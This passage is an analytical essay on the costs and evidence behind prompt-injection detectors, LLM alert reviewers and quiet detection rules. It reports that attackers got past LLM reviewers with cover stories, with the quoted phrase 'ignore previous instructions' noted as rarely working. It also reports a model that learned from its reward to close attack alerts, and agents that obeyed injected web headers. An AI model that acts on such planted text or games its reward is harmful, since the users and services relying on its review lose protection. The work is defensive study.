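The first row applies to a service that pays for reviews, because each referral is a hit, but the service also needs to know the number of referrals. That number depends on the base rate of attacks. Attacks made up 70% of the test, which is why the system referred so much of it. Of the 1,521 harmless texts, it referred 155 without the model, or about 10%. At that rate, the invented service would have about a million referrals a month and pay $5.1 million to review them.

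Even this may be too favourable. About two thirds of the test texts were inside one of five fixed wrappers, and the wrapper alone was enough to tell whether a text was an attack. On distinct texts without wrappers, the false-positive rate was 21.1%, again counting referrals.

The records also showed that the main detectors caused few of the 23 wrongly blocked texts in the version without the model. A guard meant to check the assistant's answers had instead run on the start of each question. It was triggered mostly by words such as "password", and blocked a user's question about how to reset a forgotten password.

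Llama 3 classified 1,628 of the referrals, taking about 2.5 seconds for each. It labeled 90 as not malicious, of which 57 were harmless and 33 were attacks. The system kept all 90 in the queue. Dropping them would have avoided 90 reviews but missed 33 attacks, which seems a poor trade-off.

This trade could be a good one where attacks are rare. The 33 attacks were about 2% of the attacks that the model judged, while the 57 harmless texts were between 37% and 54% of the harmless ones (the exact share can't be worked out from the published counts). When nearly every referral is harmless, removing a third to a half of the reviews is often worth missing 2% of the attacks. Still, the model would have kept between 46% and 63% of the harmless texts that reached it, many times the 5% in the invented example.

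### Language models as reviewers

A language model that can judge a filter's hits might replace the human reviewer. The most encouraging results come from small tests. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 classified 98 of 100 network alerts correctly and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 96. On another set, Claude recognised 4 of 5 attacks and 27 of 30 false alarms. Because that set had only five attacks, Claude's true recall could be anywhere from about 28% to more than 99%.

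*CORTEX* (2025) reports that several cooperating models produce substantially fewer false positives than a single model. That reduction alone is weak evidence of better detection, because a model can also produce fewer false positives by dismissing more alerts of every kind, including real attacks.

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack. They gave GPT-4.1 one alert at a time and let it search the surrounding logs before it closed the alert or escalated it to a person. They tried five common ways of organising the model's work. The best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%.

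The model often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong. With one method, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, and 30.3% when they found at least one. Asking the model to review its own decision didn't help. With one method, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong.

Running the five methods side by side and escalating any alert that at least one flagged would have caught 199 attack alerts (88%), along with 143 harmless ones. Running them in series, so that all five had to flag an alert, would have caught only 32 attack alerts (14%), with no false alarms.

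Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which splits the work between several copies of the model. One copy proposes a decision, another challenges it without seeing the first copy's private reasoning, and a third decides. Closing an alert requires stronger evidence than escalating it. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated only about 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones.

This is a large improvement, but the test may have been easy. Two rules about web-server errors raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so a fixed rule that escalated every alert from those two would have caught 97.8% of attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA. Nobody could have known to write that rule without already knowing which alerts were attacks. Still, the test provides little evidence about a reviewer's hardest task, separating attacks from harmless triggers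 of the same rule. Tsegai and colleagues also designed AIDA after studying failures on these same alerts. On the other hand, GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may do better.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested newer models in a simulated company network. The models removed 90% of the false positives they were given, but also dropped 31% to 44% of the attacks.

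The table applies these measured rates to the broad rules' 2,000 hits, on the assumption that confirming an attack prevents a loss of 10,000 dollars and that every system costs 1 cent per hit. That cost is probably too low for systems that run many searches.

| Judge of the 2,000 hits | Attacks kept | Harmless hits kept | Reviews | Net value in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 100% | 100% | 2,000 | 50,000 |
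| The invented model | 95% | 5% | 105 | 56,500 |
| Llama 3 in the layered defence | 98% | 46% to 63% | 930 to 1,250 | 52,400 to 54,000 |
| Canale's models | 56% to 69% | 10% | about 203 | 32,600 to 40,400 |
| Best of the five GPT-4.1 methods | 60% | 0.1% | 6 | 35,700 |
| AIDA | 97% | 1.2% | 29 | 58,000 |

The rates come from different material, so the table doesn't show which model is best, but it does show that a judge's recall matters more here than how many harmless hits it removes. The best GPT-4.1 method would leave people almost nothing to read, but the service would be better off reviewing all 2,000 hits. A model that keeps 5% of harmless hits has to keep at least 84% of the attacks to be worth using.

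A poorly chosen reward can teach a model to close alerts that people should review. Canale trained a small model by reinforcement learning, giving it 1 point for closing a harmless alert, −1 for closing an attack, 0.5 for sending an attack to a person and 0 for sending a harmless alert. If an alert has probability p of being an attack, closing it earns 1 − 2p on average and sending it earns 0.5p, so closing is better whenever p is below 40%. In the invented service, where a hit is worth reviewing at a precision of 0.05%, such a reward would favour closing almost everything.

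Canale suspects that the model learned this incentive. Before reinforcement learning, the model closed 36% of attack alerts of kinds missing from its training data. Afterwards, it closed between 43% and 86% of them, depending on the run.

An attacker can also argue with a language model, which isn't possible with a fixed rule. In Canale's tests, plain commands such as "ignore previous instructions" rarely worked, but cover stories did, such as one that described a debugging program as authorised for an urgent repair. The attacker saw the model's verdict and could try again. A small version of Gemini wrongly closed 19 of 46 attacks before the attacker tried any trick, and the attacker got 56% of the others past it within eight attempts. The larger Gemini 4 wrongly closed 4 of 28 without any trick, and the attacker got 17% of the rest past it.

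Canale's remedy resembles the upper threshold that Kramár and colleagues used. A fixed policy sends the riskiest alerts directly to people, and the model may close the rest only when it reports high confidence. In three simulated runs, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks. The policy ensured that 102 of those 127 reached a person, so the model could affect only the other 25. Gemini 4 lost none of the 25 and cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. With so few attacks, the rule of three implies that the true loss rate could still be as high as 12%, and the model lost four attacks in three further runs.

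A service that wants to check its own judge faces the same shortage of attacks. To support a recall of 95% by the rule of three, it would need about 60 attacks, and the judge would have to catch them all. At 6 attacks a month, collecting them would take 10 months of reviewing every hit from the broad rules and cost $100,000. Seeded tests would be far cheaper, but their reliability would depend on how closely the seeded attacks resembled real ones.

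Replacing human reviewers entirely would also save the invented service only 527 dollars a month, the cost of reviewing the 105 documents that remain after the model has judged the broad rules' hits. If the service blocked those documents automatically, it would block about 100 harmless ones. Anthropic can accept automatic refusals because a mistaken refusal mostly just annoys a user. A service that deletes documents or locks accounts would probably do better to pay the 527 dollars.

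## What a quiet detector shows, and when to keep it running

At the commercial security centre that Teuwen and Zambon studied, more than 99% of the rules meant to raise alerts never raised one in 390 days. Other rules fire constantly but never find an attack. Before deciding whether to keep either kind, a defender needs to know why it has found nothing.

### Why a detector finds nothing

Suppose the service in the invented example worries about documents that tell its AI assistant to change a supplier's bank details. It has never seen such an attack. It writes three rules and inserts one seeded test a month for each. After a year, reviewers have not confirmed a single real attack:

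| Invented rules, one year | Hits, without the tests | Cost of reviewing them | Seeded tests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working rule that never fires | 0 | 0 | 12 of 12 |
| Working rule that is always wrong | 600 | 3,000 dollars | 12 of 12 |
| Broken rule | 0 | 0 | 0 of 12 |

Each hit from the noisy rule costs 5 dollars to review. If catching an attack averts a loss of 12,000 dollars, the rule has to catch one every four years to cover its review costs. A year of harmless hits is too little evidence that it will catch fewer. By the rule of three, 600 hits without an attack show only that the rule's precision is below 0.5%, and it breaks even at about 0.04%. To show that its precision is below break-even, reviewers would have to read 7,200 hits without finding an attack, at a cost of 36,000 dollars. It makes more sense to narrow the rule than to spend that much testing it.

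You can't tell the broken rule from the quiet one by hits alone. Someone may have misspelled a phrase, an upgrade may have stopped documents from reaching the scanner, or the hits may go to a mailbox that nobody opens. A seeded test can expose all of these faults, but only if the test document follows the same route as a real one, from upload to the reviewer's decision. Monthly tests add $60 a year per rule in review costs, and a sudden fault would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average.

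### What a year without hits shows

Suppose a working rule would catch 30% of these attacks. If an average year brought 10 attacks, the rule would flag 3 on average, and about 5% of years would pass without a hit. A year without hits is therefore consistent with an average of up to about 10 attacks a year.

Veterinary officials face a similar problem when a country claims to be free of a cattle disease that nobody has detected there. Martin, Cameron and Greiner (2007) developed a method for calculating how much confidence such a claim deserves, in *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources*. According to *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (2024), this is now the reference method for complex surveillance systems.

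The calculation starts with a prior, the chance that attacks are present before anyone looks at the detector's record. Let s be the chance that the detector would have fired at least once if they were. Bayes' theorem then gives

chance that attacks are present after silence = prior × (1 − s) / (1 − prior × s)

Imagine 100 services like this one, 20 of which receive attacks. If s is 30%, the detector fires on 6 of those 20. That leaves 94 services without alerts, and 14 of them receive attacks, so silence lowers the chance of attack from 20% to about 15%. If s is 90%, the detector fires on 18 of the 20, and only 2 of the 82 services without alerts receive attacks, or about 2%.

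The chance of firing equals the rule's recall only if there is exactly one attack in the year. With more attacks, the rule has more opportunities to fire. Veterinary researchers therefore choose a "design prevalence" first, which is the lowest level of infection they want to be able to detect. For a rule with 30% recall that catches or misses each attack independently, the choice makes a large difference:

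| Attacks in the year, if any are present | Chance of at least one hit | Chance that attacks are present after a silent year (20% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 15% |
| 3 | 66% | 8% |
| 10 | 97% | 0.7% |

Silence from the same rule is therefore good evidence against a steady stream of attacks but poor evidence against a single one. But if all 10 attacks copied one text that the rule doesn't match, the rule would miss them all, and the last row would be far too optimistic.

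The method also assumes that reviewers investigate every false alarm and prove it false. Under that assumption, a noisy detector with no confirmed attacks supports the same conclusion as a quiet one with the same recall. But the noisy detector's reviewers can dismiss a real attack. If they miss 30% of the real attacks they review, a detector with a 90% chance of flagging an attack has only a 63% chance of producing a confirmed one. When no attack is confirmed, the chance that attacks are present then falls from 20% to 8.5% instead of 2%.

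Evidence from several silent years adds up. *Application of techniques for the quantitative analysis of complex surveillance systems* (Cameron and Martin, 2011) describes the result as a cumulative probability of freedom from disease. If nothing changed between years, ten silent years would lower the 20% to 0.7%, even for a detector with only a 30% chance of firing each year. But new attackers can appear. If attacks have a 5% chance of beginning each year, the figure never falls below about 12% for that detector, or below 0.6% for one with a 90% chance of firing. The 2024 review warns that the chance of a new introduction is almost impossible to estimate from data, because too few similar cases exist. For an attack that nobody has seen before, that chance will have to be guessed.

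### The Tripwire study

DeBlasio (2018), in *Countering financially-motivated malicious actors on the Internet*, reprints a 2017 study in which silence was much stronger evidence. DeBlasio and three colleagues built Tripwire, a system to find websites from which someone had stolen users' passwords. It registered accounts at about 2,300 websites, using a different email address for each account and the same password for the website account and its email account. Nobody had a legitimate reason to log in to these email accounts, so a login suggested that someone had stolen the password from the website.

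Between June 2015 and February 2017, the email provider reported such logins for 19 websites. As far as the researchers knew, only one of those breaches was already public. One of the websites belonged to a company with more than 45 million active customers.

The logins could also have meant that someone had broken into the email provider or the researchers' own database. To rule this out, the researchers relied on more than 100,000 email accounts that they had never used on any website, and nobody logged in to those. Thieves logged in to 30 accounts, all of which the researchers had used to register on websites. If a thief had stolen the full list and picked 30 accounts at random, the chance of picking only registered ones would have been less than one in 10^30.

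The researchers also occasionally logged in to some control accounts. These logins were in effect seeded tests, and the provider reported every one. Even so, the study lost about ten weeks of login records in spring 2015 because of a misunderstanding about how long the provider kept them. Anyone unaware of the gap could have mistaken it for ten weeks without a breach.

Silence about a particular website meant much less, because a thief might try only some of the stolen passwords. If a thief tried one in ten and Tripwire had two accounts at the website, it would have only a 19% chance of detecting the breach. DeBlasio and colleagues also examined 50 publicly known breaches that Tripwire had missed. Its silence was no evidence about nearly all of these websites, because it had no accounts there. Twenty-nine were too obscure for the researchers' list or not in English, and at nearly all the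 others the program had failed to register an account or could not have registered one.

UC San Diego's *Computer Scientists Develop Simple Tool to Detect Website Data Breach* extrapolates Tripwire's findings to the whole internet and puts the breach rate at about 1% of websites a year. Tripwire detected breaches at 19 of 2,300 websites in 20 months, which is closer to 0.5% a year. The true rate at those websites could well be higher, since Tripwire misses some breaches, but the websites were mostly popular English-language ones and may not represent the rest of the internet.

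### When a quiet rule is worth its upkeep

A rule that never fires has no hits to review, so only its upkeep counts against it. If there is at most one relevant attack a year, the service should keep the rule when

yearly chance of an attack that the rule would catch × loss averted > yearly upkeep

Dividing a quiet rule's yearly upkeep by the loss averted when it catches an attack gives the break-even chance of a catch each year. Suppose upkeep is 320 dollars a year, with 60 dollars for seeded tests and 260 dollars for a few hours of a rule writer's time. If catching an attack averts a loss of 12,000 dollars, the break-even chance is 320 / 12,000, or about 2.7%, which is roughly one attack every 37 years.

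This chance already includes the rule's recall. If the rule catches 30% of attacks, the chance of an attack in a given year has to be about 9%. Attacks that another detector would have caught don't count.

Ten silent years can't show directly that the chance is below 2.7%, because at exactly that chance they would happen 76% of the time. By the rule of three, it would take about 112 silent years to show with 95% confidence that the detection rule isn't worth its upkeep.

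The Bayesian calculation gives an answer sooner, but it depends heavily on the assumptions. The calculation again starts with a 20% chance that attacks are present and a 30% chance that the rule catches one in a given year if they are. The rule then has a 6% chance of catching an attack in its first year, which makes it worth 720 dollars. After one silent year it is worth 536 dollars, and after three it is worth 284 dollars, less than its upkeep. On these assumptions, the service should retire the rule after three silent years.

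That changes if attacks can begin later. If they have a 5% chance of beginning each year and then continue until the rule catches one, the rule's chance of catching an attack in the coming year settles at 5%, no matter how long it stays silent. The rule would then always be worth at least 600 dollars a year.

But the 30% could also mean that the rule has a 30% chance of matching an attacker's wording at all. An attacker whose wording it doesn't match could continue for years without setting it off. Only 30% of new attackers would be detectable, so the rule would be worth at most 180 dollars a year in the long run, and the service should retire it after one silent year.

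The service can't settle these questions from its own records, but it can ask whether someone could plausibly profit from the attack, whether similar services have been attacked this way, and whether the rule looks for something the attacker can't avoid. A rule that flags any change to a supplier's bank details is more likely to have high recall than one that looks for a particular sentence.

Veterinary economists make a similar calculation. According to the 2024 review, they add the cost of surveillance to the expected cost of missing an infection and look for the programme with the lowest total. Researchers in Denmark used this approach to compare two ways of inspecting pork for bovine tuberculosis.

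A detector also prevents no loss if nobody acts on its hits. DeBlasio and colleagues told 18 of the breached websites what they had found. Six replied, and only one confirmed a breach, which it already knew about. None had notified its users by the time of the study. Almost all of Tripwire's hits may have been correct, but they probably prevented little harm at those websites.

### Early warning

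*Quantitative evaluation of complex surveillance systems for pest and disease detection* lists early detection and supporting claims of freedom from disease as the two main uses of disease surveillance. A quiet rule can also provide early detection if its first hit leads the service to protect itself against later attacks.

Suppose an attacker starts sending one malicious document a month, and without the rule the service would discover this only after the tenth. A rule with 30% recall would catch 3 of the 10 on average. If the first hit led to a fix that stopped all later attacks, the rule would prevent 7.7 on average. If each attack costs 12,000 dollars, preventing the additional 4.7 through early warning would add about 56,000 dollars to the rule's value.

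This is probably too generous, because it assumes that the reviewer recognises the first hit from a rule that has never fired before and that the service can find a complete fix within a month. The service might also hear about the attack first from another victim or a security researcher. Even if everything goes well, the rule has a 12% chance of missing the first six attacks.

### A comparable record

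A fixed rule can show whether an attack is becoming more common, as long as nobody edits it. The 32% rise in malicious injections that Help Net Security quotes came from repeating a scan with an unchanged rule. After someone edits the rule or retrains a learned detector, new counts can't be compared with old ones, because a change in hits may come from the detector rather than from attackers.

A quiet rule usually has too few hits to show a trend. Suppose a rule has no hits one year and 3 the next. If attacks arrive at a steady average rate, 3 hits spread over two years would all fall in the second year one time in eight. Five hits would do so only one time in 32, so they would be better evidence of a rise. Hits could also rise because there are more documents, and they could fall because attackers have changed their wording rather than given up.

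A service that stores its documents can get such a record without running a rule continuously, because it can write the rule later and run it on the old documents. The record therefore justifies keeping a rule running only if the service deletes documents soon after scanning them, or if someone will use the trend to make a decision.

### Deterrence

A detector could also be quiet because it deters attacks. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2005) argue in *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* that an intrusion detector's value comes from this deterrence. In their model, a detector benefits a firm only if its recall is above a critical level, which depends on what attackers gain and what they risk.

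Their earlier paper, *Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security* (2002), explains how this works. A dishonest user compares the gain from an attack with the expected penalty, while the firm compares the cost of investigating a user with the loss it might avert. Every dishonest user would attack if the firm investigated nobody, but if it investigated everyone, nobody would attack and the investigations would waste money. The two sides therefore settle at rates of attack and investigation where the expected penalty just cancels the gain from an attack and one more investigation just covers its cost.

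Suppose an investigation costs 5 dollars, always finds an attack if there is one and averts a loss of 10,000 dollars. An attacker gains 600 dollars and pays a penalty of 1,000 dollars if caught, so the firm has to catch 60% of attacks to make them unprofitable. These numbers are invented, and the results follow from the paper's formulas if at least one user in a thousand is dishonest:

| Detector | What the firm investigates | Users who attack |
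|---|---|---|
| None | 60% of users | 0.05% |
| Recall 80%, false-positive rate 10% | 75% of alarms | 0.006% |
| Recall 50%, false-positive rate 10% | All alarms and 20% of other users | 0.09% |

With the better detector, the firm can catch 60% of attacks by investigating alarms alone. The attack rate falls until attacks make up 0.05% of the alarms, which is the break-even precision for an investigation. With the weaker detector, investigating every alarm catches only half of the attacks, so the firm must also investigate some users who set off no alarm. Those extra investigations are worthwhile only if 0.05% of the users without alarms are attackers. Since the detector already flags half of the attackers, the total number of attackers must be higher than with no detector. A weak detector can therefore increase attacks, and Cavusoglu and colleagues conclude that some firms would be better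 off without one.

In the 2005 version, a firm that configures its detector optimally is never worse off for having it. *Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies* (Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu, 2007) adds that two badly configured tools can be worth less together than one alone, even when each has some value by itself.

The model requires values for the attacker's gains and penalties, which *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2003) acknowledges are difficult to estimate. The model also assumes that attackers know how good the detector is, so it doesn't apply to a secret rule. Publishing the rule might deter some attackers, but it would show others which phrases to avoid.

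A bigger problem for the invented service is that someone who plants text in a document is often anonymous and risks almost nothing. In the model, if the gain from an attack exceeds the expected penalty even when the firm investigates everyone, every dishonest user attacks regardless of the detector's recall.

Detection can also deter attackers by making attacks less profitable. DeBlasio and colleagues never named Tripwire's email provider, so a thief who knew about the system could avoid it only by avoiding all the large providers, where most of the stolen passwords would be useful. This deterrent seems more relevant to anonymous attackers than a legal penalty.

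The service can't measure deterrence from a rule's lack of hits, because the rule would also have no hits if nobody had considered the attack. Unless attackers know about the detector and have something to lose, it seems safest to value deterrence at zero.

### Injection attempts in web headers

*Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) shows how rare some attacks are. It reports a scan by the security company Signals Corps of 217,097,223 web responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 crawl. The scan found 7,959 websites with headers aimed at AI systems, nearly all of which pointed to another resource, such as a file with guidance for AI agents. Only 30 websites sent injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks.

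The search was noisy, because another 1,709 websites matched its keywords without addressing AI systems. Of about 9,670 matching websites, one in 320 had an injection attempt, and one in 1,200 had an attempt that wasn't a prank. At the invented price of 5 dollars per website, reviewing them all would cost about 48,000 dollars, or 6,000 dollars for each of the 8 attempts that weren't pranks. Andrews calculates that a rule based only on header names would have wrongly flagged 910 websites.

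Khodayari and colleagues' scan makes instructions in headers look much more common. According to trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026), headers contained 7,887 of the study's confirmed instructions, or 51.2%. But that figure counts matching strings from three sources, including protective notices, while Signals Corps counted websites, so the two results are compatible.

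Signals Corps also tested three Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The models found the test headers but didn't act on them by default. When the user's prompt told them to follow the website's directions, they did so in 7 of 9 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 40% to 97%. The result still suggests that the value of a header rule depends heavily on how much authority users give a website. Andrews recommends alerts on what an agent does after fetching a page, which would also cover instructions that don't arrive in headers.

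### Why learned detectors are rarely quiet

A fixed rule can look for something so unusual that harmless documents never contain it. A learned detector with a threshold low enough to catch many attacks will usually also flag some harmless documents in a large stream.

The invented service scans 120 million documents a year. Even with a false-positive rate of one in a million, a learned detector would produce 120 false hits a year. Reviewing them would cost 600 dollars, almost twice the quiet rule's entire upkeep. To average less than one false hit a year, the detector would need a rate below one in 120 million. By the rule of three, showing this would take 360 million harmless documents without a false hit, or three years of traffic.

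The detector also costs money when it finds nothing. At a hundredth of a cent per document, it costs $12,000 a year to run, so it would have to catch about one extra attack every year to pay for itself. By contrast, adding a phrase to an existing list adds almost nothing to the cost of a scan.

The service could raise the threshold until the hits stop, but it might then miss nearly every attack. A detector can also be quiet because it doesn't work on the material, as with the classifier that relied on "2026" and flagged nothing on AgentDojo.

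### When to retire a rule

The best reason to retire a quiet rule is that the attack can no longer do any damage. If an agent's software removes headers before the model reads a page, a rule for injections in headers prevents no damage, however many websites send such injections. If the invented service starts confirming every change of bank details by phone, it may no longer need a rule for documents that request such changes. The service should test the new protection before retiring the rule, since the protection may be broken too.

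A rule can also become redundant when a newer detector catches the same attacks. The service can check this by running both on its seeded tests and on any real examples from elsewhere. If the new detector is a language model, the service should repeat the comparison after every model update.

If a rule fails a seeded test, the service should find out how long it has been broken and rerun it on stored documents from that period. Then it can decide whether a repair is worthwhile. If a rule is worth 600 dollars a year and costs 320 dollars a year to maintain, its surplus is 280 dollars a year, so an 800-dollar repair would take almost three years to pay for itself.

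The same surplus limits how many false alarms the service can accept from the rule. It covers 56 reviews a year, so if a harmless newsletter starts setting off the rule every day, the service should add an exception or retire the rule.

Deleting a rule removes the work of maintaining it, but the service should keep its text, its seeded tests and the reason for retiring it. If another company later reports the attack, someone can restore the rule within minutes and search the stored documents for earlier cases.
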